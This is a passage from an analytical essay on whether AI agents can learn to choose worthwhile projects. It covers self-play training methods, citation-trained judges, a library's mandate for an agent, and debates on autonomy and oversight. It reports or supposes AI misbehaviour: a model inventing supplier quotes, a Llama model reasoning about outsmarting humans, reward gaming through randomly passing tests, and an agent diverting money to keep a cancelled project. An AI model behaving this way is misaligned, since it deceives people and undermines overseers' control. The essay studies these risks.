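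| Share people keep | Agents 5 times as fast | Agents 50 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 33.6 | 100 |

Once agents are fast, reducing the human share matters more than making them faster. At $d = 0.1$ and $k = 50$, infinitely fast agents would raise the gain only from 8.5 to 10, while halving the human share to 5% would raise it to 14.5. This gives a company a strong reason to let agents make more of the decisions. But the formula measures only the amount of finished work, not its value. If handing over those decisions reduced the average value of a project by more than about two fifths, the faster process would produce less total value than the slower one.

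The 70% in the session study is a share of planning decisions, not of time, so it is not the share $d$. A decision can take a few seconds, and the 30% that Claude makes may take it almost no time. $d$ can also change, because people have more to review when agents write more code and more to choose among when agents propose more projects.

Anthropic already has this problem in code review, where its engineers cannot keep up with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company described this as an example of Amdahl's law. A later study of the company's workforce found that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Some of that time may come from sessions that people left open while doing something else. But work on setting up, directing and supervising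 AI systems also grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. In NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, one engineer describes facing "an army of Claudes", each needing attention.

Individual employees at Anthropic seem to have sped up more than the company as a whole, though the comparison is rough. Those who used its most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before October 2025, but said the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty.

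If $k$ were 12 and the total gain were 2, the formula would give $d \approx 0.45$, meaning that almost half of the original work had not sped up. If $k$ were only 4, $d$ would be a third. The lower value of $k$ may be more realistic, because METR regards the employees' answers as very weak evidence. The answers came from informal polls that people completed with little effort. The work that did not speed up may not consist of human decisions, either. Researchers have to wait for training runs and experiments, and an agent that chose the experiments would have to wait too.

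The doubling is hard for outsiders to check. It rests partly on benchmark scores, which cover tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster.

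### More code than finished software

Outside the AI companies, faster coding has led to a much smaller increase in finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines records of AI tool use with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compares developers' activity before and after they adopted a tool with that of similar developers.

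Researchers led by the MIT Sloan economist Mert Demirer measured coding activity by counting commits, which are saved sets of changes. Tools that complete a line as the developer types raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan, this resulted in only 50% more projects and 30% more releases, the versions that developers make available to users. Data from four large app marketplaces showed a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage.

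Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links. Somebody has to decide on a release's features, review its code and deal with users, and these steps hold the release back however fast the code is written. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how readily one replaces the other, is 0.25. If AI work became 16 times cheaper relative to human work, developers would therefore use only twice as much of it for each hour of their own, because $16^{0.25} = 2$.

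The speed limit formula gives a similar result. If developers write code 2.8 times as fast and make 1.3 times as many releases, $d$ is about 0.64, which would mean that nearly two thirds of the work behind a release was something other than writing code. This is plausible for established software and close to what Brooks expected.

But commit counts may overstate how much more developers achieve. An agent can commit after every small step, where a person would have committed once at the end. It may also need several commits to fix something it broke in an earlier one. Anthropic's workforce study found that engineers were making about five times as many commits as six months earlier, and warned that more code is not necessarily better code. If each commit now contains less useful work, coding has sped up less than the 180% figure suggests, and the gap left for human bottlenecks to explain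 is smaller.

Developers may also adopt an agent just when they are about to start a large piece of coding, which would raise their commits even if the agent did nothing. Matching them with similar developers reduces this problem but can't remove it if their plans were never recorded. Large projects also take time to release, and the most autonomous tools are so new that some of the work done with them may not have come out yet.

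None of these explanations accounts very well for the flat usage figures. A shortage of reviewers would reduce the number of new apps, but the marketplaces received more new apps, and total app use did not rise. Developers may be building things that few people need. Because code now takes less work to write, they can carry out ideas they would once have dropped, and if those were their weakest ideas, the additional apps would be worse than average. The AI Village's first-aid website, which took minutes to build and had no measured audience, is an extreme case.

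Flat usage doesn't prove that the projects were poor. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so a better app may take users from a worse one and leave the total unchanged. App marketplaces also leave out much of the software that companies and libraries make for themselves. The library's reminders and the port of Bun to another language, for example, would add no downloads however well they worked. An app can also take years to attract users.

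To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to follow individual projects from the first idea to the users. A long queue of finished changes awaiting approval would suggest that review is the bottleneck. Many releases with hardly any users would suggest that developers are choosing the wrong projects, especially if those who had talked to users beforehand did better. Alfonso Graziano, an AI technical lead at the software company Nearform, told LeadDev that generating more code can just move the bottleneck. For the library, hiring a second code reviewer would get the reminders released sooner, but it would not help residents who had never wanted them.

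## Training systems to set their own tasks

The library would gain more from an agent that could predict whether residents wanted reminders than from one that could build reminders faster. Coding agents get little practice at such predictions because standard training rewards them only for completing tasks that someone else chose.

### Training with verifiers

Developers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Each training episode begins with a task, such as a bug report and its tests. The model makes several attempts and a verifier checks them. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. As Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, point out, people no longer have to write out the reasoning behind each answer, but they still supply the tasks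 and the means of checking them. Training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; p \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\left[V(p, s)\right],$$

where $D$ is the collection of tasks, $s$ is one task's specification, $V$ is the verifier, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ answers $s$ with program $p$. The weights affect how the model answers, but they do not affect $D$, which determines what it has to answer. Training can therefore improve the programs but cannot reward a good choice of task.

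Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the text reminders and three pass all 20 tests. Training strengthens whatever those three had in common. If the model had instead replied in one attempt that the reminders were not worth £2,000, that attempt would have failed every test and earned the same reward as a broken program, even if the model was right. This kind of training therefore encourages the model to build whatever people ask for.

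A model trained on assigned tasks can still learn something about choosing. Its original training text contains many accounts of people deciding what to work on, and a long task involves smaller decisions, such as which experiment to run next. Practice at those decisions may help explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did so well in TasteVal, but the decisions all serve a goal the model was given. Training on human preferences, in which people compare two answers, usually doesn't teach a model to set its own goals either, because it also begins with somebody's request. Nachkov and colleagues think their small model kept proposing calculators and prime-number checkers partly because nobody had trained it to generate tasks.

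### Choosing what to practise

Researchers were rewarding machines for choosing tasks long before coding agents existed. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 2000s, in which one agent invented questions for another to answer. Systems that set their own tasks are called autotelic, and many of them choose by learning progress, which is how fast their success rate is changing. For a goal $g$ at time $t$,

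$$LP_t(g) = \left|c_t(g) - c_{t-k}(g)\right|,$$

where $c_t(g)$ is the current success rate and $c_{t-k}(g)$ is the rate $k$ attempts earlier. Suppose a robot arm always manages to touch a cube, never manages to stack two, and has improved from 30% to 50% at pushing one. Its learning progress is 0 for touching and stacking and 0.2 for pushing, so it practises pushing. Once pushing stops improving and stacking starts to, it switches. The formula uses the absolute value so that the arm will also return to a skill it is losing. CURIOUS, a system from 2019, chose among goals for a simulated robot arm in this way. Its designers supplied the kinds of goal and the tests for success.

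Voyager (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to propose tasks in the video game Minecraft and to write programs that carried them out. GPT-4 suggested each new task from a description of the player's surroundings, possessions, and past successes and failures. Voyager saved the programs that worked for reuse. The suggestions relied on GPT-4's existing knowledge of the game and a prompt to make as many different discoveries as possible, with no training to improve them.

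OMNI, also from 2023, combined the two approaches. An agent that chooses tasks only by learning progress can spend its time on trivial variations, such as collecting two stones, then three, then four, because it can improve at each. OMNI asked a language model which of the learnable tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent could already do. This added a human standard, but only as the model's guess, and a task such as collecting diamonds in a game can be interesting without being useful to anyone.

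### The reward in Absolute Zero

Zhao and colleagues trained a language model to propose tasks as well as solve them. As the proposer, the model writes short Python programs and inputs for them. As the solver, it answers three kinds of question about such programs: what output a program will give, what input would produce a known output, and what program would turn given inputs into given outputs. A Python interpreter runs every proposal to find the right answer and rejects programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results when run twice.

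The solver earns a reward for right answers. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate $\bar{r}$ over eight attempts at the task:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1, \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

| Successes in eight attempts | Success rate | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
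| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

A task that the solver never manages gives it no successful attempt to learn from, and one that it always manages has nothing left to teach. Among the rest, the proposer earns most when the solver succeeds once in eight attempts. It should not aim for quite that level of difficulty, though, because eight attempts give only a rough measure. If the solver's true chance of success is $p$, the proposer's expected reward is

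$$(1 - p) - (1 - p)^8,$$

which peaks at about 0.65 when $p$ is about 26%. At 5%, the expected reward is only 0.29, because the solver fails all eight attempts about two times in three.

The formula doesn't account for anyone's needs. One program the model used for its tasks replaces each number from 0 to 4 with another number from a fixed list and adds up the results, so that the input 1, 2, 3 gives 4. If the solver got this right in one of eight attempts, the proposer would receive a reward of 0.875. It would receive no reward for proposing a repair to the library's spreadsheet export if the solver succeeded every time. This makes sense for training, because the solver has nothing more to learn from that repair, but it would be a bad way to decide what the library should build.

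Training on self-set tasks raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on tasks collected by people. In mathematics alone it averaged 39.1, below the 45.8 reached by a model trained on mathematics problems collected by people. Larger models gained more, with average scores rising 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

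People still supplied a great deal for this training, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as using no external data. The model had already trained on a huge amount of human writing and code. People also chose Python, the three kinds of question and the checks, and provided one program to start from, which returns its input. Oversight is still necessary, because a Llama model trained in the same way sometimes produced alarming reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans".

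Rewarding the proposer contributed surprisingly little. In tests on another 7-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 46.8. The average was 45.4 when Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and left the proposer to respond to prompts. It was 43.8 when they instead removed the examples of past tasks, and the request for something different, from the proposer's prompt. Showing the proposer its past tasks and asking for something different therefore raised the average about twice as much as rewarding it did. This fits the behaviour of Nachkov and colleagues' agent, which repeated tasks that it had failed to record.

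### Planting and repairing bugs

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) argues for training on real software, because a person who practised with only a Python interpreter could master Python without learning much about the programs people write in it. The paper's model receives a working codebase, finds out how to run its tests, plants a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes tests fail and that every changed file contributes to the failure. The same model must then repair the code, given the original tests. If a repair fails, the code containing it becomes another task.

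The reward for planting a bug is $1 - 1.8\bar{r}$ when the solver sometimes succeeds, −0.8 when it always or never does, and −1 when the bug fails the checks. For valid bugs, this is the Absolute Zero reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it favours the same level of difficulty.

A model with 32 billion parameters gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-bench Pro after training on tasks it set itself. Throughout training, it scored higher than a copy that practised on the same codebases with bug reports and tests written by humans. This is strong evidence that a system can generate its own exercises in repairing software, although the scores have a standard error of about two points.

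As in Absolute Zero, scoring the model's choice of task by difficulty helped very little. When Wei and colleagues rewarded the model only for planting a valid bug, whatever the solver's success rate, it did almost as well. The instructions they gave the model mattered more. When they only asked for bugs, it made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned more when they told it to delete large pieces of code or undo old changes recorded in the project's history. A copy that practised only on bugs from earlier runs improved less than one that generated new bugs throughout training.

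Wei and colleagues also explain how a sufficiently clever proposer could earn the highest reward while the solver learned nothing. It could write a test that passes at random 26% of the time. Requiring tests to give consistent results would not prevent this, because a test could calculate its result from the text of the solver's code. The same code would always get the same result, but results would be effectively random from one attempt to the next. A proposer that could not write such tests could still set only multiplication problems, adding digits as the solver improved to keep the difficulty right. The solver would then practise nothing but multiplication.

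These strategies are theoretical, and a model would need some awareness of its own training to find the cleverest ones. As a remedy, Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large and varied collections of real code and stopping the proposer from moving far from its original instructions. In effect, this limits how far the system can pursue its own reward for choosing tasks.

Later systems match tasks to the solver more closely. *Socratic-SWE* (2026) has the model extract reusable skills from records of its past attempts, then uses them to propose repair tasks that target its weaknesses. A task is used for training only after the system confirms that the code runs, the fault is reproducible and a solution exists. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a teacher model, whose checked solutions help identify tasks from which the student can learn. After two rounds, starting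 from 101 bug reports, the student solved 31.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, up from 27.7%. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, it solved 17.2%, up from 11.0%. Without a teacher, the gain on SWE-bench Pro was 2.6 points smaller.

In all of this work on codebases, the tasks are repairs. A model that plants a bug can use the original code as the right answer, but it has no equivalent for a program that nobody has written. Deleting the library's waiting-list feature and restoring it would be a good exercise, but it would not show whether residents wanted a waiting list.

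### Systems that rewrite programs

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that modifies itself. It reads records of its own failures, decides what to improve and rewrites the code that connects its language model to its tools. The system tests each new version on a coding benchmark and keeps an archive of versions from which it can develop others, so a version with a mediocre score can still lead to a better one. The agent has real freedom over what to change, but its goal is to raise its score on a benchmark that people picked.

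AlphaEvolve (2025), from Google DeepMind, has less freedom over its goal. People give it a problem, a starting program and an evaluation function that scores solutions. Language models propose changes to the program, and the system builds on those that score well. It can discover algorithms that no person has thought of, because there are so many possible programs. But it cannot work on a problem until somebody writes the evaluation function. For the library, that would mean measuring the value of reminders, accessible pages and waiting lists on one scale.

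| System | What proposes | What scores the proposal | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURIOUS | A rule that picks among goals | Change in success rate | Kinds of goal, simulator, tests for success |
| Voyager | GPT-4 | No score for the choice of task | Minecraft, an overall aim |
| OMNI | A rule that picks among tasks | Learning progress and a model's view of what is interesting | The games and possible tasks |
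| Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero | The model in training | Success rate over eight attempts | Pretrained model, Python, three kinds of question |
| Wei and colleagues' self-play | The model in training | Validity checks and success rate | Real codebases, instructions for planting bugs |
| *Socratic-SWE* | The model in training, using past attempts | Checks that the task works and has a solution | Real codebases |
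| Liang and colleagues' SWE-growth | A model that plants bugs | Checked results from a teacher | 101 bug reports, a teacher model |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent rewriting its own code | A coding benchmark | The benchmark, a fixed language model |
| AlphaEvolve | Language models rewriting a program | An evaluation function | The problem, a first program, the evaluation function |

### Training on people's opinions

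To train an agent to judge which projects are worth building, developers need a reward that reflects a project's value. They could ask experts to compare pairs of proposals, train a model to predict the experts' choices, and reward the agent when the model predicts that experts would prefer its proposal.

An expert can compare two proposals in minutes, but can judge only how promising they look. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts' ratings of research ideas poorly predicted the quality of the finished work. An agent trained on such ratings could learn to write proposals that appeal to experts without choosing better projects. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) notes that most systems for generating research ideas are trained on qualities that people can judge at once, such as novelty, clarity and feasibility.

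Some researchers want to capture one person's judgement instead of a general opinion. *TIGER* (2026) is about generating ideas tailored to a researcher's taste, and *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) has a similar aim. An agent trained on the library manager's past decisions might propose projects that she would approve more often. It would also learn her blind spots, so if she had never considered residents who have only a landline, its proposals would overlook them too.

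### Training on citations

Citations are a public record of which scientific papers other researchers have used. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The two papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had received significantly more citations. The researchers trained a model, called Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper based on the titles, abstracts and dates.

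The best version of the judge was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and the difference of 11 pairs could easily be chance. The trained judge did equally well on papers from 2025, after its training data ended, so it had not merely memorised which papers became famous. It also picked the paper with the higher peer-review score 88.5% of the time. It still beat the untrained model when Tong and colleagues compared papers linked to the same researcher, so it was not just recognising famous authors or institutions.

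If predictions and citations followed a normal distribution, 82.7% accuracy on pairs would correspond to a correlation of about 0.86 between the judge's estimates and citations. A developer who cares about usefulness would also need to know how well citations measure it. Suppose citations have a correlation of 0.4 with usefulness, and the judge's estimates are related to usefulness only through citations. The correlation between the estimates and usefulness would then be $0.86 \times 0.4 \approx 0.34$. Better predictions of citations could never raise it above 0.4.

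Tong and colleagues then used a judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. The model writes a group of $G$ ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea earns its share of wins:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if idea $i$ beats idea $j$ and 0 if it loses. An idea that beats five of its seven rivals earns about 0.71. This avoids having to put an absolute value on any idea, but it also means that some idea earns a high reward even if all eight are worthless. An agent trained by comparisons alone would get no practice at recommending that the library build nothing.

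Three other language models compared the trained model's ideas with those of the same model before training, and preferred the trained model's for 81.5% of papers. When Tong and colleagues instead trained the model using a judge that had never trained on citations, its ideas were preferred 73.0% of the time, so much of the improvement did not depend on citation data. The citation-trained judge made a larger difference for papers published after the training period, with 83.0% compared to 70.5% for the other judge.

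Nobody carried out any of these ideas, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that language models' opinions may not reflect the ideas' true potential. Models that share assumptions about what sounds important could all agree and be wrong. Kale and colleagues also trained an idea generator to predict and pursue citations, and tried to make the evaluation less circular. They compared its ideas with historical ones that addressed the same research goal, giving weight to the historical ideas' impact. The trained generator did better than the original model, but the impact of its ideas was again an estimate.

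Citation counts also reflect popularity. A method that thousands of researchers can use will usually collect more citations than the solution to a problem that affects a few hundred people, regardless of which matters more. Some important papers go unnoticed for years, and a judge trained on early citations would learn to undervalue similar work. An agent that proposed only fashionable topics could earn a high reward without giving researchers any new ideas about what to study.

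### Training on results in the market

Software has more direct measures than citations, such as sales, continued use or fewer missed bookings. These reflect people's behaviour instead of their opinions, but they take a long time to collect. Absolute Zero can collect eight attempts at a task almost immediately. The library's test of reminders takes 15 months, so eight in a row would take ten years. If 100 libraries each tested one project at a time, they would produce only 80 results a year, while Scientific Judge had hundreds of thousands of pairs to learn from.

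Shorter tests would supply more results but make them noisier. Suppose reminders reduce missed bookings from 10% to 8%, and the library tests them for three months on half of its 1,300 bookings. About one time in ten, chance would make the reminders look harmful. A change with no effect would look helpful about half the time. These errors would average out over enough libraries, so training would still be possible but more expensive.

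Even with more data, an agent could still exploit a bad measure. An agent rewarded for reducing missed bookings could make the booking page so tedious that only the most determined residents finished. Profit can be exploited too. In the competitive vending-machine simulation, Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers, and training on the final balance would strengthen that behaviour whenever it increased the balance and went undetected. A developer could penalise dishonesty and lost users, but would then have to detect the dishonesty and decide how much each lost user matters.

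Records of past projects also contain results only for what somebody built, so an agent trained on them cannot learn whether the library was right to reject a waiting list. To provide the missing results, some organisations would have to build a few projects that looked unpromising. This is cheaper than it used to be because agents can write the software, but users would still have to put up with the projects that turned out badly.

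### What would have to change

To start useful projects, an agent needs evidence about the people it might help. Its training episodes would have to begin with an organisation's records, complaints and opportunities to ask questions, instead of a finished task. To test whether an agent uses this evidence, researchers could have it write two proposals for each of 20 libraries, one based on that library's records and the other on a different library's. Staff at each library would then choose the better proposal without knowing which was which. If they chose at random, they would pick the one based on their own library's records in at least 15 of the 20 cases only about 2% of the time, so chance would be an unlikely explanation for such a result. If they picked it in about half the cases, that would suggest the agent was writing proposals that would suit any library.

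The agent must also learn to estimate value, including the value of doing nothing. It could record the benefit it expects from each idea before work begins. The libraries would then build the ideas it rated highest and a random selection of the rest, and compare the results with its estimates and the managers' own. Without the random selection, nobody would know whether the rejected projects were worse. An agent with good judgement should also decline to build anything when every project would lose money.

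Results after release have to affect the system's later choices. A developer can test this by training two copies of a model, one on the true results and the other on the same results shuffled among the projects. Both copies then predict how well new projects will do. If the first is no more accurate than the second, it has learned nothing from the outcomes, even if its proposals have improved in style. Tong and colleagues' comparison with an untrained judge serves a similar purpose.

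Since those results arrive over months, the agent needs a memory that lasts as long. Suppose the library rejects a waiting list in January because residents without internet access could not join it. When the agent returns in June, it should not propose the same waiting list again, but it should reconsider if staff mention that residents can now join by telephone. To do this, it needs to remember why the library rejected the waiting list as well as the rejection itself.

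### Whether present methods are enough

Nachkov and colleagues expect language models to become strong open-ended agents if developers train them for it, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that taught models to reason. They see no reason why a model could not learn through experience skills such as managing memory, exploring productively and selecting tasks that build towards an abstract goal.

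Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and model designs could produce the judgement to choose which problems to work on. Anthropic thinks it possible but unlikely that more data and computing will never produce this judgement, and that progress will have to wait for a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer, the design that all current leading models use. It sees an early sign of improvement in its test of research decisions, where newer models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice more often. It suggests that models might learn this judgement as they learned to explain why a joke is funny, which they once could not do.

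The two positions partly concern different skills, so they are closer than they seem. A program can check whether an agent has chosen a task that is new and suitably difficult, so developers can reward these skills with current methods. Absolute Zero already rewards suitable difficulty. Anthropic is unsure about the skill of choosing a project worth doing, which no program can check. Its early evidence bears on this skill only indirectly, because the researchers in those sessions had already chosen the problem.

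Models learned to explain jokes without an automatic verifier, which gives some reason for optimism that they can also learn to judge a project's value. But people can tell almost at once whether an explanation of a joke is right, and they have written a great many explanations. Good evidence about a project's value takes much longer to collect and rarely covers the projects that people turned down. Models may therefore learn this judgement more slowly, even if nothing about their design prevents it.

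Anthropic also argues that AI research could speed up greatly without better judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. This is plausible where experiments are quick and their scores are informative. It applies much less to the library, where one experiment uses up 15 months of bookings.

The systems from Absolute Zero to SWE-growth improved on benchmarks with known answers, and Scientific Thinker improved as judged by other models. A further test would be to train an agent on the results of past projects and compare its choices with those of an untrained copy, in organisations the agent had never seen. If users' later behaviour showed that the trained agent chose better projects, that would settle much of the question of whether training can teach a system to choose what to build.

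## Permission to choose, and whether it should be given

Even an agent that had learned to choose good projects would need somebody's permission to start them. People have sometimes given permission without much evidence that the agent could choose well. Andon Labs gave Luna a shop and $100,000, and the AI Village staff gave their agents free weeks, largely to find out what would happen. Conversely, a library could have an agent that predicted the value of projects better than the manager does, and still allow it only to make recommendations.

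### A mandate for the library

A mandate reduces $G$, the set of everything the agent might do, to a smaller permitted set $G_M$. With a remaining budget of $K$, the agent's problem becomes

$$\text{choose } g \in G_M \text{ to maximise } \mathbb{E}[B(g)] - C(g), \quad \text{subject to } C(g) \le K.$$

The library might write the following terms.

| Part of the mandate | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Make the meeting rooms easy to book and keep them in use, for all residents, including those who telephone |
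| Budget | £200 a month in total, including computing and upkeep |
| Data the agent may read | Bookings without names, server logs, complaints that staff pass on |
| Actions it may take alone | Repair faults, build prototypes on a copy of the system, make changes to staff screens that staff can reverse within a day |
| Actions that need approval | Contact residents, read names or telephone numbers, change the public booking page, sign a contract |
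| End | Six months, unless the library renews it |
| Who answers for harm | The manager for what she approves, the library for everything the agent does |

Under these terms the agent could propose the text reminders but not start them, because they cost £2,000 and involve contacting residents. It could build the telephone booking form, test it on a copy of the system and offer it to the librarian.

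The library can enforce some terms without relying on the agent to follow them. A payment card with a £200 limit works however the model interprets its instructions, and so does a database account that cannot open the table of names. Such limits matter especially for coding agents. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) point out that developers can block an agent's contact with outsiders if they control all the code it can run. An agent that writes and runs new code can create security breaches they did not foresee. The limits should therefore be set in systems the agent cannot rewrite, such as the bank's.

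Suppose the agent wrongly tells a group that the library has cancelled its booking, and the group loses the money it spent on a speaker. The library can pay compensation, which the agent cannot, and it may have a claim against the company that supplied the agent, depending on the contract and the law. Naming the manager as the responsible person helps only if she has time to check the agent's work and the power to stop it, because otherwise she takes the blame for decisions she could not have changed.

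### Whether the system needs goals of its own

The manager also works under a mandate. The town council gave her a purpose and a budget, and she chooses projects within them. An agent could do the same by working backwards from the purpose. To keep the rooms in use, it could add reminders, which might reduce missed bookings. Nobody asked for reminders, but they serve a purpose that people set. On this view, a system that chooses projects needs only a broad mandate.

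Some philosophers require more before they call a system an agent. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) distinguish merely self-driven systems, which can keep working without human feedback, from systems whose actions are authentic, meaning that they grow out of the system's own experience. In their model, an agent's actions depend on what it has learned and done so far, the ways it can act, and its surroundings, and those actions in turn change all three. Every autonomous system starts with goals from a designer or from nature, but an agent also forms new ones while pursuing them. A capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then set out to crack open anything it finds.

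Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil applied this model to two systems from 2023. Coscientist, a language model connected to web search and laboratory equipment, could plan and run a chemistry experiment, but its memory reset after each one, so they considered it closer to a tool. The other system was a simulated town. Each character started with a "seed memory", a paragraph about their job, relationships and personality, and added their experiences to it. When a person prompted one character to hold a Valentine's party, it invited nine others, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought these characters fitted the model inside their simulation, and that combining this kind of memory with tools like Coscientist's might produce a real artificial agent.

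Agents have arguably come close to this since. Those in the AI Village keep their own memory files and write their own tools, and o3 kept looking for a spreadsheet after the week's goal had ended, which looks like an aim it formed along the way. The spreadsheet had never existed, so an agent that can form new aims may still choose them badly.

The formula for choosing a project doesn't require the benefit function to come from the agent, so a mandate seems to be enough for the job. Whether the agent forms aims of its own matters more for how people should treat it and how far they can trust it. The library has a practical reason to care, because a project that serves the mandate should end when it no longer does. The library could test this by cancelling the reminders. If the agent kept proposing them under other names, or diverted money to keep them running, it would be treating the reminders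 as ends in themselves. Old notes in its memory file could produce the same behaviour, so the library should repeat the test with those notes removed.

The seed memory is much like a mandate. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil see it as the place to set out an agent's role and rules, but they worry that too many instructions would stunt the agent's development as an individual. They also ask whether it would be better to build only self-driven systems, which people could keep treating as instruments with fail-safes. This seems the better choice for a library that wants its rooms in use, since it doesn't need the agent to develop as an individual.

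### Keeping direction with people

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that even extremely capable AI can take the form of services, each doing a bounded task with limited time and resources. People could ask for new services, and other services would develop them. A goal as broad as curing cancer would be split into many jobs, such as modelling cells, designing experiments and comparing proposals, with people overseeing funding and patient treatment. Drexler sees little that a single agent with an open-ended goal could add.

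He also argues that people can keep strategic decisions without losing much, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Missile defence and financial trading may require a machine to act before anyone could respond, but strategy usually allows time to think, and an approved strategy can include fast responses. For instance, the manager could agree in advance that the agent may send reminders by email if the text delivery company fails.

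Drexler thinks an adviser uncertain about people's preferences should set out costs, benefits and risks separately instead of combining them into one score. The manager would then decide how to weigh the room-hours freed by reminders against easier booking for blind residents.

An agent that advises the manager can still influence her decision through what it tells her. If the library rewards the agent for room-hours freed, the agent gains by exaggerating the case for reminders. Drexler proposes optimising advisers for the quality of their advice about each option rather than for getting people to choose a particular one. The library could reward accurate forecasts, so that exaggeration would lower the agent's score. But the library can check forecasts only for the projects it builds, so the agent could raise its score by steering the manager towards projects that are easy to predict. Drexler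 also acknowledges that competition may favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* criticises his report for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many jobs. In *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler replies that his abstract model fits present reality "quite well", although language models differ greatly from anything he had expected. A service can have a narrow job even if the model behind it can do almost anything. But permissions and instructions then have to limit the service, because the model that repairs the spreadsheet export could plan the library's budget equally well.

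The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A "genie" carries out a high-level command and waits for the next one. A "sovereign" has an "open-ended mandate" to act on its own in pursuit of aims that may be broad and very long-term, according to the definition quoted in a 2020 blog summary also called *Superintelligence*. The library's agent falls between the two, because it chooses its own projects but works for six months on a small budget. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom considers the line between genies and sovereigns a fine one. For example, a genie told to "improve the library" might never finish.

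Bostrom was concerned with machines far more capable than people, and he did not think genies were clearly safer, partly because a genie may depend on a single person's commands. One possible safeguard for either type is a preview, in which the system describes what it will do before acting. *Superintelligence 15* notes that a preview of a complicated plan has to be a summary, so it helps only if the system recognises which details might bother the reader. If the system doesn't know that residents would hate a text message at six in the morning, it may leave the time out of the summary.

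Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents. They divide systems into five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces output. At the fourth, people decide which functions exist, and the model decides which to use, when and how. At the highest, the model creates and runs new code.

This scale doesn't measure freedom to choose projects. An agent repairing the library's export is at the top of the scale because it writes and runs code, even though it has no say in what to build. A system that printed a five-year list of projects for human programmers could be at the bottom. Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints", so an agent confined to a copy of the booking system might not count as fully autonomous. Their objections apply most strongly to an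 agent that chooses a project and carries it out in the live system.

They mainly argue that the risks to people grow as people give up control. Actions that are safe individually can combine to cause harm, and an agent with access to a bank account can empty it. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. This is a strong argument for an independent check before an irreversible action, but a weaker one against letting an agent build a prototype that a librarian can delete.

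Mitchell and colleagues conclude that full autonomy has no clear benefit, although they also find that autonomy can make systems more helpful and efficient. They prefer semi-autonomous systems with clear boundaries and reliable ways for people to override them. The library's mandate, with its approvals and end date, is closer to this arrangement than to full autonomy.

### The case for delegation

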